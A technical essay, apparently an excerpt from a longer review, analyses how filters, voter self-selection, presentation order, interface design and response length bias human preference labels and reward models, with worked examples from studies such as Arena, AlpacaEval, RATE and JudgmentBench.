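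The two preferences add in log-odds. If humans chose the longer response 60% of the time, it would win 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12) = 78% of the kept pairs. Preferences for quality add in the same way. If both judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and choose independently given the pair, a reward model trained on the kept labels learns the sum of their rewards.

An agreement filter can therefore help if the AI judge gives quality more weight, relative to length, than humans do. Suppose that being better and being longer each add 1 to the log-odds of a human choosing a response, while for the AI judge they add 2 and 0.5. In the kept labels they add 3 and 1.5. Length has more influence than before, but quality now has twice as much influence as length rather than the same amount.

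Keeping only the pairs on which human annotators agree amplifies majority tastes in the same way. If three annotators each independently choose the longer response 60% of the time, it wins 77% of their unanimous votes. All these figures are calculated, without direct evidence. One could test them by counting how often the longer response wins in one dataset before and after an agreement filter.

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which selected 26 million pairs from a collection of 40 million. One filter kept a pair if its label matched the prediction of a reward model trained on human-verified data and also matched either the verdict of a group of AI judges or the prediction of the project's best current reward model. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model,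 but adding filtered pairs did.

Their final model with 8 billion parameters was also less easily misled by style. It scored 86.5% on the part of RM-Bench where style favours the wrong answer, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. So agreement filters don't always produce a model that is more easily swayed by style, though this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect because the new model also had far more data and new human labels. In a smaller experiment, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human checking.

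A benchmark gain doesn't show what a filter selected on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), keeping the longest 10% of pairs produced a better reward model than random selection. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that labels in public datasets often conflict with an independent reward model, and recommends filtering by reward. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, but others may conflict only because the reward model scores responses by different criteria than the labelers used.

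Filters based on human agreement can remove a lot of data. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor and researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, where 1 is perfect, and credit it partly to their filtering, so the score is little guide to how far annotators agreed before the filter. Such filters remove some carelessness, but also some real disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs, even after leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences.

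### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer can also drop whole annotators, and some ratings seem worthless. In PRISM, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report this case in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and examine the effect of leaving out inconsistent annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated on a 100-point scale how harmful it would be to answer prompts on themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance they would expect in random sets of that person's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency.

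The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11.

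Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, which weakens the inconsistency measure. Someone who distinguishes a parent's worried question about drugs from a request for a drug recipe will have a higher variance on that theme than someone who rates both at 90. The filter may therefore remove people who make fine distinctions as well as careless ones. Recorded traits can't replace the filter, since demographics, politics and psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency.

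PluriHarms contains ratings of harm, not choices between writing styles, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. But the 13-point gap is too large to treat the removed annotators' ratings as random noise around a shared average. If inconsistent annotators also preferred different response lengths, removing them would change the length bias, but this study doesn't show in which direction.

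### Users who never vote

On public comparison sites, selection starts before anyone cleans the data, because voting is voluntary. By February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, but one vote can cover a conversation with several prompts, so these totals don't give the share of users who never vote. Termignon and colleagues list self-selection among the limitations of their ranking. They also exclude about 5% of conversations because of personal data, which may remove more conversations about some subjects than others.

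Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users prefer the longer response and half prefer the shorter one. If 60% of the first group vote but only 40% of the second do, the longer response wins 60% of the recorded votes. Whether a comparison is recorded depends on its label and the responses' lengths together, so this selection biases the odds ratio.

Clicks and copies are even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are inclined to act. Suppose 70% of users like the factual answers they get and 70% like the casual conversation. If 60% of satisfied users copy factual answers but only 5% copy conversation, the copy rates are 42% and 3.5%. A developer who counted every uncopied response as a failure would conclude that users dislike conversation.

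The method estimates the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that a user who likes it copies it. It is provably unbiased if it correctly estimates how likely each uncopied response is to be one the user liked. The copy rate alone isn't enough to estimate this likelihood, because a rate of 42% could mean that 70% of users liked the response and 60% of them copied it, or that 60% liked it and 70% of them copied it. The experiments simulated copying on datasets with known ratings, so they don't show how well the method separates the two chances for real users.

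### Recovering what a filter removed

Logging every dropped pair, with its label and the rule that removed it, lets an analyst check what a filter did. In the agreement example, the filter keeps 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the longer response wins 350 of those. It wins only 150 of the 500 dropped pairs, so an analyst who combined the log with the kept pairs would find that the humans chose the longer response half the time.

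If keeping every pair is too expensive, a developer can retain a random tenth of those that fail the filter. This would keep about 15 wins for longer responses and 35 for shorter ones, and counting each of these pairs ten times restores the original balance. The general method, inverse probability weighting, weights each kept record by 1 divided by its probability of being kept. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) uses it for comparisons that enter the data only when a person has encountered both items. Without the weighting, highly visible items would count too much. The analyst has to estimate the probabilities in that case, but a developer who retains pairs at random knows them. Weighting can't recover pairs that had no chance of being kept.

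Weighting also brings back the noise the filter was supposed to remove. If most of the 500 disagreements came from careless annotators, the reweighted labels reproduce their errors. One alternative is to screen annotators on separate questions with known answers, so that the filter doesn't use the preference labels, though this still changes whose preferences the data represent. Another is to train on the filtered pairs but have careful annotators judge a random sample from the whole pool. If longer responses won 70% of the filtered pairs but only 50% of that sample, the reward model would be learning a preference for length that careful readers don't share.

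## Presentation order and the rating interface

Filters act after annotators have chosen, whereas the display acts before, and it can affect careful readers as well as careless ones because one response has to come first. In the causal graph, order and interface (O) is the only cause of the label that a designer can set at random for every judgment. Any pair can be shown in either order without changing the text of the responses. A designer can't randomize whether a response is correct while keeping the rest of its text fixed, and a randomly chosen annotator still brings all their traits at once.

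Deciding the presentation order, O, by coin toss removes every arrow into O, so order is independent of the prompt, the content of the responses, the models that wrote them and the person who judges them. An analyst can then estimate the average order effect without bias just by comparing how often responses win when shown first and when shown second. Each response also has the same chance of getting the better position, so order doesn't bias the labels towards any model or style.

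### What randomising leaves behind

Randomizing the order of two responses keeps the order effect from favoring either one on average, but the effect still shrinks the estimated gap between their scores. Suppose Y1 scores one point higher than Y2 on the log-odds scale, and coming first adds 0.5 to a response's score. Y1 then wins σ(1.5) = 81.8% of the time when it comes first and σ(0.5) = 62.2% when it comes second, for an average of 72.0%. A Bradley-Terry model that ignores order would estimate the gap as log(0.72/0.28) = 0.94 instead of 1.

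For small gaps, the estimate is the true gap multiplied by about 4p(1 − p), where p is how often the first response wins when the two are equally good. Here p is 62.2%, so the factor is 0.94. If p were 86%, the factor would be 0.48, and the estimate would be about half the true gap.

Shrinking all measured differences in quality by the same proportion wouldn't change which response scores higher. But annotators may skim the second response more when both are long, which would shrink these differences more among long responses than among short ones. A reward model trained on these labels would then underestimate how much quality matters in long responses.

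If the project recorded the order, an analyst can add a term for it:

P(first response wins) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + b).

In the example, Y1's log-odds of winning are 1.5 when it is shown first and 0.5 when it is shown second. The reward gap is half their sum, 1, and b is half their difference, 0.5. After training, the developer discards b and keeps r.

### Order effects in human annotators

Measured position effects in human annotators range from almost nothing to very large. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Response 2 won 41.6% of comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether annotators favoured the response they read last or stronger models had supplied Response 2 more often. The second explanation would add an arrow M → O and open the path O ← M → Q → L. Randomising the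 order within each pair would have ruled it out. Without randomisation, an analyst who knew which model wrote each response could still estimate the position effect b alongside the models' strengths, as long as models appeared in both positions.

Kirk and colleagues randomised positions when they invited PRISM participants back to compare four models side by side. Participants ranked the model in the last position best in 28.6% of trials, and the model in each of the other three positions best in 23% to 24%. Chance would give 25%, so the effect is small.

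*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and human annotators were over 90% consistent on average. A large order effect is therefore unlikely. Low consistency would have been harder to interpret, because people also change their minds at random. With a reward gap of 1 and no order effect, each judgment favours the higher-reward response with probability 0.73, so two independent judgments agree only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. To detect an order effect, one has to check whether the reversals favour one position. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a suitable design, in which people judge pairs in both orders and each annotator gets a separate bias score.

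The largest order effect comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a code editor extension that showed programmers two completions of their code, one above the other, in random order. Programmers pressed Tab to accept the top completion or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and they chose the top one in 86% of votes. Tab is the easier keystroke, which may explain part of this effect. Assigning the keys at random would show how much.

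The Copilot Arena ranking has no term for presentation order. Its estimated model strengths range from −0.15 to 0.07, a gap of 0.22, so the best model would beat the worst only 55% of the time. If order shifted every vote by the same amount, the real gap would be about 0.45.

However, order may instead matter because some programmers accept the top completion without comparing it with the other. For this reason, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which reuses these votes, keeps only those for the second completion. The best correction depends on which account is true. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the top completion wins 86% of the time when the two are equally good. The table gives the gap an analyst would estimate.

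| How order acts | No order term | With an order term | Keeping only votes for the bottom completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shifts the log-odds of every vote by 1.8 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 72% of voters take the top completion without comparing | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

So each correction works under one account and fails under the other. Response times in Copilot Arena are some evidence about which account is right. Programmers took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 seconds to choose the bottom one, and they took longer over similar completions only when they chose the bottom one. Chi and colleagues infer that choosing the top completion was not automatic. But 6 seconds is also long enough to read one short completion and accept it as good enough. In that case, a vote for the top completion would show only that the programmer found it acceptable.

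### Order effects in AI judges

Results for AI judges are poor evidence about people. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play as each participant and hold its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the model in the last position best in 7.2%. The human participants slightly favoured the last position.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, showed AI judges each pair of responses in both orders. The judges chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%. Their judgment of the responses was the same in both orders in only 64.8% of comparisons.

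Showing every pair in both orders has the same limit as choosing the order by coin toss. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that the net effect of order is then to pull choice rates towards 50%. The order effect can also be unstable. In the same paper, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day, so a value of b estimated from one run would be wrong for the other.

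### Order within a response

Annotators also read each response from top to bottom, so its opening could influence their judgment too much. Termignon and colleagues call this "prefix bias", but the paper they cite for it, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), measures a different effect. Kumar, He and colleagues put statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical responses and checked which version a reward model scored higher. One model, trained on votes from a legal advice forum, scored the "woman" version higher about 90% of the time.

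That is a worrying result about reward models, but no human judged the altered responses, and the statements changed the text rather than the order of its parts. A test on people could shuffle a list whose order doesn't matter, such as gift ideas, so that some annotators see the best idea first and others see it last.

### Speed and model names

If one response appears sooner, annotators may read it first or judge its model more favorably. Copilot Arena prevents this by waiting until both completions are ready before showing them. Chi and colleagues still estimate a coefficient of −0.17 for a model's latency, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.00. This may be due to chance, or models may take longer on code that they also handle badly. It can't reflect impatience with the slower completion, because programmers couldn't see which one had taken longer.

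Speed affected which votes were collected, which is a selection effect (S). Programmers were less likely to accept either completion after a long wait, and the developers changed how they paired models to cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. A designer could measure the effect of speed on choices by adding a random delay to one response.

Showing model names would add a direct arrow M → L, because people's opinions of the companies could affect their votes. compar:IA and Copilot Arena hide the names until after the vote, but revealing them then could teach regular users to recognise a model by its style. Kirk and colleagues gave the models new aliases in each trial, which at least stops participants from carrying an opinion about an alias into later trials. A designer could measure the effect of a name by showing the same response under randomly chosen names, then telling participants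 afterwards that the names were random.

### The same text, rendered or plain

Language models usually write formatting as markup, such as asterisks around a word to make it bold. The interface can render this markup or remove it, so a designer can randomise the formatting annotators see without having a language model rewrite the responses.

Varying only the rendering avoids the main weakness of rewriting experiments such as those in *RATE*, where the rewriter also corrected typing errors. Suppose a response with headings and bold type beats a given rival 60% of the time when rendered and 50% when plain, and the rival looks the same throughout. The words, facts and model are identical in both conditions, so the ten-point difference is the effect of visible formatting on these annotators and can't be explained by the model route or the content route.

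The test can't show whether formatting affects ratings as a shortcut or by making the response more useful, since bold type may impress readers or help them find what they need. In the plain version, leftover asterisks would add clutter, and a table without its columns may be unreadable. Models also write differently when they use headings and bullets, so their text may read worse with the formatting removed than if it had been written as prose. The test doesn't measure the effects of length or tone, which no display setting can remove.

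A reward model receives the same text whichever display the raters saw, so if a developer pooled equal numbers of labels from both displays, the model would learn a win rate of 55%, which is wrong for both. The developer should either train on labels from the display that users will see or give the reward model an input that identifies which display produced each label.

### Ties and required reasons

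The answer options also influence the label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave annotators no option for equally good responses, so that they would look closely at small differences. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Forced choices can therefore record distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

Weak influences also matter more when two responses are close in quality. An order effect of 0.5 changes the chance of winning by 12 percentage points when the responses are equally good, but by only 2 points when the reward gap is 3. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Response 2 led by 5.1 points, of which 3.7 came from verdicts of "slightly better". Randomising the order makes this effect harmless on average. But style isn't randomised in the same way, so if annotators break near-ties by choosing the longer response,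 the reward model will learn to favour longer responses. Annotators sometimes pick a winner even when ties are allowed. In *PARIKSHA*, human annotators did so in 53% of the comparisons in which they had marked both responses as hallucinated.

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* also had to write down why they preferred a response. This requirement may make annotators read more carefully, or it may steer them towards qualities that are easy to name, such as completeness, and away from ones that are harder to name, such as tact. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of annotators for a reason before they choose and the other half afterwards.

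### Ratings against choices

Asking people to score each response separately can produce a different winner from asking them to choose between responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two methods could give contradictory preferences for about 60% of its feedback. Many of these contradictions involved ties. People rated the responses as equal in 40.8% of cases and ranked them as equal in 30.9%. When the ratings favoured one response, the rankings agreed more than half the time.

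Kirk and colleagues had the same people rate and rank the same four conversations. The two methods produced the same favourite in 68.8% of trials. For a typical pair of models, they agreed on the order nearly four times in five. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness scores. But its annotators always gave the scores first, and may have made their preferences fit the scores.

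Yang and colleagues designed JudgmentBench to compare pairwise choices with a more detailed method, scoring against a rubric (a list of criteria that add or subtract points). They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The 51 lawyers who judged the answers started with a randomly assigned method and alternated between the two from one task to the next. They scored three answers against a rubric for one task, then compared three answers in pairs for the next. They could skip a task outside their expertise but could not skip a method.

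| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, per task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs in which the better answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking matches the intended order, and 0 means it has no relation to it. The correlations differ far more than the win rates because they pool the judgments of many lawyers. Each lawyer's choices were only moderately accurate, but the errors mostly cancelled out. Pooling rubric scores didn't help as much because the answers tied on about three quarters of individual comparisons on positive criteria.

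The same lawyers used both methods, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But no lawyer judged the same task both ways, so the comparison can't show how often they would contradict themselves. The standard of quality is weaker, because the better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The length experiment described earlier suggests that the lawyers' choices partly followed length. The rubrics may also have measured something other than the intended quality. In a sample of five, most criteria concerned completeness, while the intended levels also differed in nuance and judgment.

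JudgmentBench therefore shows that choices recovered this particular order better and faster, but not that they did so through better legal judgment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the time saved may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. A developer who collects choices because they are faster should expect to spend some of the time saved checking for such shortcuts.

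### Does the interface reveal a preference or form it?

One view is that annotators already prefer one response and the interface records that preference with some error. Different interfaces should then agree once enough judgments are averaged. Another view is that annotators form their preference while answering, so the question itself influences what they prefer. In that case, interfaces can continue to disagree no matter how many judgments are averaged.

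There is evidence for both. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, individual participants often contradicted themselves, but the average ratings, the amounts people said they would pay, and their top-ranked choices all put the four models in the same order. We would expect this if each method recorded a shared preference with error. In JudgmentBench, by contrast, the two methods still gave very different results after pooling. Lawyers using the rubric counted what it listed, so adding more lawyers would not have recovered whatever it left out.

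The interface probably affects the label more when the two responses are close in quality than when one is clearly better. For close pairs, the definition of L(x; y1, y2) should therefore include the answer options and the display as well as the presentation order. The reward model learns an average over the interfaces the project used.

Showing two responses at once can also affect the label. Termignon and colleagues observe that seeing responses side by side makes differences between models more noticeable but can hide how good either response is in absolute terms. Chatbot users usually see only one answer. They might never notice a small difference in tone that decides a close comparison, whereas a missing warning would matter just as much even if both responses in the comparison had left it out.

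## Measuring the effect of length and formatting on human labels

Length is harder to assign at random than display order or the rendering of bold type, because someone has to rewrite the response. Researchers also estimate the effect of length in several other ways, and these methods often measure different effects.

### Four effects of length

Suppose a developer tells a model to write longer answers, and its win rate against a fixed reference answer rises from 50% to 60%. An editor then removes every fact the longer answers added, pads the answers to keep their length the same, and finds that they win 47% of the time. The instruction raised the win rate by ten percentage points overall, but the extra words alone lowered it by three.

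Let Y(1) be the long version of a response and Y(0) the short version, and let L(y) be 1 if response y beats the reference and 0 if it loses. Four quantities are worth telling apart:

- The total effect, E[L(Y(1)) − L(Y(0))], includes whatever else changes when a response gets longer. In the example it is ten points. It tells a developer what would happen to the win rate if the model wrote more.
- The controlled direct effect, E[L(long, q) − L(short, q)], holds the content fixed at q. In the example it is minus three points. It tells a developer whether annotators reward words that add nothing.
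- The effect on the treated averages L(Y(1)) − L(Y(0)) over only those responses that are already long. It shows how much their win rate owes to their length.
- The effect on the untreated averages the same difference over only the short responses. It shows what they would gain from being longer.

The last two can differ greatly. Suppose lengthening an answer adds 20 points on complicated questions and subtracts 5 points on simple ones. If 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones are to complicated questions, the effect on the long answers is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points, and the effect on the short answers is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. A developer who measured only the effect on the long answers would wrongly expect the short ones to benefit from lengthening.

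### Arena's style adjustment

The adjustment that Li and colleagues made to the Chatbot Arena ranking adds style differences, z, to a Bradley-Terry model of votes the site had already collected. For length, the difference is

z = normalise[(length_left − length_right) / (length_left + length_right)].

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. Before normalising, a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) becomes 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens. The same formula gives the differences in headings, bold type and lists. The regression then estimates the model strengths β and the style weights γ, and the ranking uses β alone.

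LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the original posting of this analysis, gives the style weights:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Normalising usually gives each difference a standard deviation of one. If it does here, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins 56% of the votes, and a response that uses lists more by one standard deviation wins 51%. Small weights can still change a ranking when many models are close together. With the full adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

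The weight on lists falls by almost three quarters when length is added to the regression. The votes are consistent with two explanations. Voters may not care much about lists, which tend to appear in long responses. Or voters may like lists, and putting material into a list makes a response longer, in which case adjusting for length removes part of the effect of lists.

The site, now called Arena, was still publishing style-adjusted text scores in 2026, when a staff member updated the public dataset after a query from andreferretti in *Text style control is out of sync*. For its search leaderboard, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* in August 2025 that the default would be an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the adjustment to emotional tone.

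In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these votes favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation, so it added a term to the regression for each effect. The changelog doesn't list current style weights, and the 2024 values come from models that few people still use, so they may not hold for today's voters.

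### Why equal length is not equal content

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their regression leaves out causes that length and substance may share, such as a worked explanation. Leaving these out can cause worse errors than a slightly inflated weight on length.

Suppose a wordy model and a terse model each include a worked explanation in half of their answers, at random. The wordy model's answers have 200 words without an explanation and 300 with one, and the terse model's have 100 and 200. If only one of two answers has an explanation, voters always choose it. Otherwise they choose at random, so each model wins half the time.

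| Wordy model | Terse model | Difference in words | Wordy model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, no explanation | 200 words, explanation | 0 | 0% |
| 200 words, no explanation | 100 words, no explanation | 100 | 50% |
| 300 words, explanation | 200 words, explanation | 100 | 50% |
| 300 words, explanation | 100 words, no explanation | 200 | 100% |

A regression on these votes would wrongly indicate that voters reward length and that the terse model is much stronger. Length is a collider because the model and the explanation both affect it. Among responses of the same length, those from the wordy model are therefore less likely to include an explanation.

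γ therefore measures the direct effect of length only if no variable left out of the regression affects both length and the vote. The effect must also have the assumed shape and be the same for every prompt, and each model must sometimes write the longer response and sometimes the shorter one. The first condition must also hold for β to measure what a model contributes apart from its style.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) contains evidence that the first condition may fail. Scale AI asks users of its chat application to choose between two responses partway through their conversations. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth.

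In the full regression, which includes loading time as well as length and formatting, longer loading times are associated with more wins. Scale AI suggests that users may think a slower response is more thoughtful, but adds that unobserved confounders could explain the result. Reasoning before answering could be one, because it slows a model down and helped Claude models win on difficult prompts. The estimated effect of length could likewise include wins caused by an unobserved confounder.

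One remedy is to measure content and include it in the regression. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* includes a judgment of each response's accuracy alongside its style. In a standard version of the analysis, adding these characteristics roughly halved the association between a model's benchmark score and its popularity, which suggests that people prefer better models partly because their responses are more accurate and better formatted. Including accuracy gives a less confounded estimate of length's effect, but the estimated model strengths then no longer reflect accuracy. A leaderboard and a study of length bias may therefore need different regressions.

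### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval benchmark had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The benchmark favoured long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They treat length as an unwanted mediator and aim to estimate the model's controlled direct effect.

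They fit the judge's choices with three terms:

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh((length_m − length_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x).

The first term compares the models' strengths. In the second, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh makes each additional word count for less, so a lead of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a lead of two gives 0.96. The third accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, d_x. The adjusted win rate is the average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

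To test this, they told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed, while the adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap may not be an error, because a concise answer may leave out something useful. The narrowing also doesn't prove that the method removed only length bias, since removing credit for useful information would narrow the gap too.

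The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also tend to choose longer responses, so closer agreement with them suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than people do, but doesn't show that the adjusted score measures quality alone.

A developer could also exploit the adjustment. Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's and win 50% of the time on half the instructions and 10% on the other half, for an average of 30%. The developer cuts the weaker answers down to a few words, and they lose every time. Leaving instruction difficulty aside, the regression attributes these losses to length and predicts a win rate of 50% at equal length. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by penalising large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression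 attributes poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length.

### Rewriting twice

Regression compares responses that already exist. *RATE*, the method of Reber and colleagues, creates the missing versions with a language model and scores them with a reward model. Write Re(y, long) for a rewrite of y that makes it long and Re(y, short) for one that makes it short. For each response, the method calculates a difference δ:

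- If y is long, δ = r(x, Re(Re(y, short), long)) − r(x, Re(y, short)).
- If y is short, δ = r(x, Re(y, long)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, long), short)).

The average δ over the long responses estimates the effect on the treated, and the average over the short responses estimates it on the untreated. Weighting the two by the number of responses in each group gives the overall average effect. The original text is not one of the texts compared.

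Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are right on average if, as they assume, side effects are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score of long and short versions.

They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because the rewriter had also corrected the errors. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as they added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

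Using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model gave a similar result for length. A review's length shouldn't affect whether it is positive, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero even when the reviews were selected so that the longer ones were mostly positive.

For real reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than *RATE* did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity. However, ordinary reward models scored little above chance in the experiment by Cai and colleagues in which GPT-4o had made the better response shorter or longer, so some reward models do seem to respond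 to length itself.

The first assumption is also less plausible for length. Shortening an answer with six facts may leave three, and lengthening it again won't restore the others. The comparison is then between a long and a short answer with the same three facts, which is close to the controlled direct effect. But lengthening an answer that started with three facts may add three more, and shortening it again may remove them. That comparison includes the value of the new facts. The two averages could therefore differ because the rewriter handled facts differently in the two groups, even if length has the same effect on the reward model's score in both.

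### Putting the rewrites before people

*RATE* measures how an attribute affects a reward model's scores, not how it affects human labels. A reward model can score longer responses higher even when its annotators did not prefer length itself, because length accompanied something they valued. Giving the same rewrites to human raters would show where the preference came from. A much stronger preference for the long versions in the reward model than in the raters would mean that the model had learned to use length as a proxy, whereas equal preferences would mean that it had learned the preference from its annotators.

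Among other changes, this would require someone to check that the long and short versions make the same points, since a rewriter can add claims that would raise or lower a careful reader's rating. Correcting pairs that fail this check would be better than dropping them, because dropping them would remove the answers that are hardest to lengthen without adding content.

The researchers would also have to replace scores with choices. They could show annotators the long and short versions side by side, but people who see two answers with the same content may choose by length because nothing else differs. Or they could have different annotators compare each version with the same third response, which is closer to ordinary labelling but less precise. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,070 independent judgments. Estimating the difference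 between two such win rates equally precisely takes about 4,270 in total.

Finally, the second assumption would have to hold for people, so a side effect such as neater prose would have to add the same amount to long and short versions on the log-odds scale. The amounts might differ if neat prose makes a long answer more tolerable but hardly matters in a short one.

Human judgments cost far more than rewrites. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 on both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews. At the median speed of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, 1,070 comparisons would take 34 hours. That would cost about $4,300 at $125 an hour, the rate at which Yang and colleagues value most of their annotators' time.

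### Reversing which legal answer is longer

Yang and colleagues had to show regenerated answers to human experts because length and quality conflicted in only about 11 of their 1,530 original comparisons, far too few for a regression to separate the two.

They invited lawyers back to judge pairs they had already judged. In each pair, the "excellent" answer stayed the same, and the model that had written the weaker answer wrote a new version of it with a target length of

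T = 2w_E − w_B,

where w_E is the number of words in the excellent answer and w_B the number in the original weaker one. If these were 1,000 and 600, the target was 1,400, so the weaker answer went from 400 words shorter to 400 words longer. Yang and colleagues accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer. They showed the two answers in random order and stopped after 300 judgments by 12 lawyers.

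| Weaker answer | Judgments | Excellent answer won before | Excellent answer won after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

To split the original advantage, they assume that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. If L is the part that goes with length and Q the rest, then

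win rate before = 50 + Q + L, and win rate after = 50 + Q − L.

L is half the drop, or 13.3 points, and Q is the remaining 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point advantage. At equal length, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time. About two thirds of its advantage is therefore associated with length. The split is nearly the same in log-odds, so the result depends little on the choice of scale.

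The intervals are wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. The share of the advantage that remains after removing length could be from 6% to 57%. If the 300 judgments had been independent, the interval around the drop would have been about eight points either way instead of fifteen. But one lawyer's judgments tend to resemble each other, so recruiting more lawyers would narrow the intervals more than collecting more judgments from the same twelve. Even these intervals don't account for the resemblance between judgments of the same task.

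Yang and colleagues say that the split does not separate length bias from substance, because regenerating an answer to hit a word count may also change its quality. If the new material improved the weaker answer enough to make it win ten points more often, whatever its length, L would fall to 8.3 points and Q would rise to 12.0. If padding made it win ten points less often, L would rise to 18.3 and Q would fall to 2.0.

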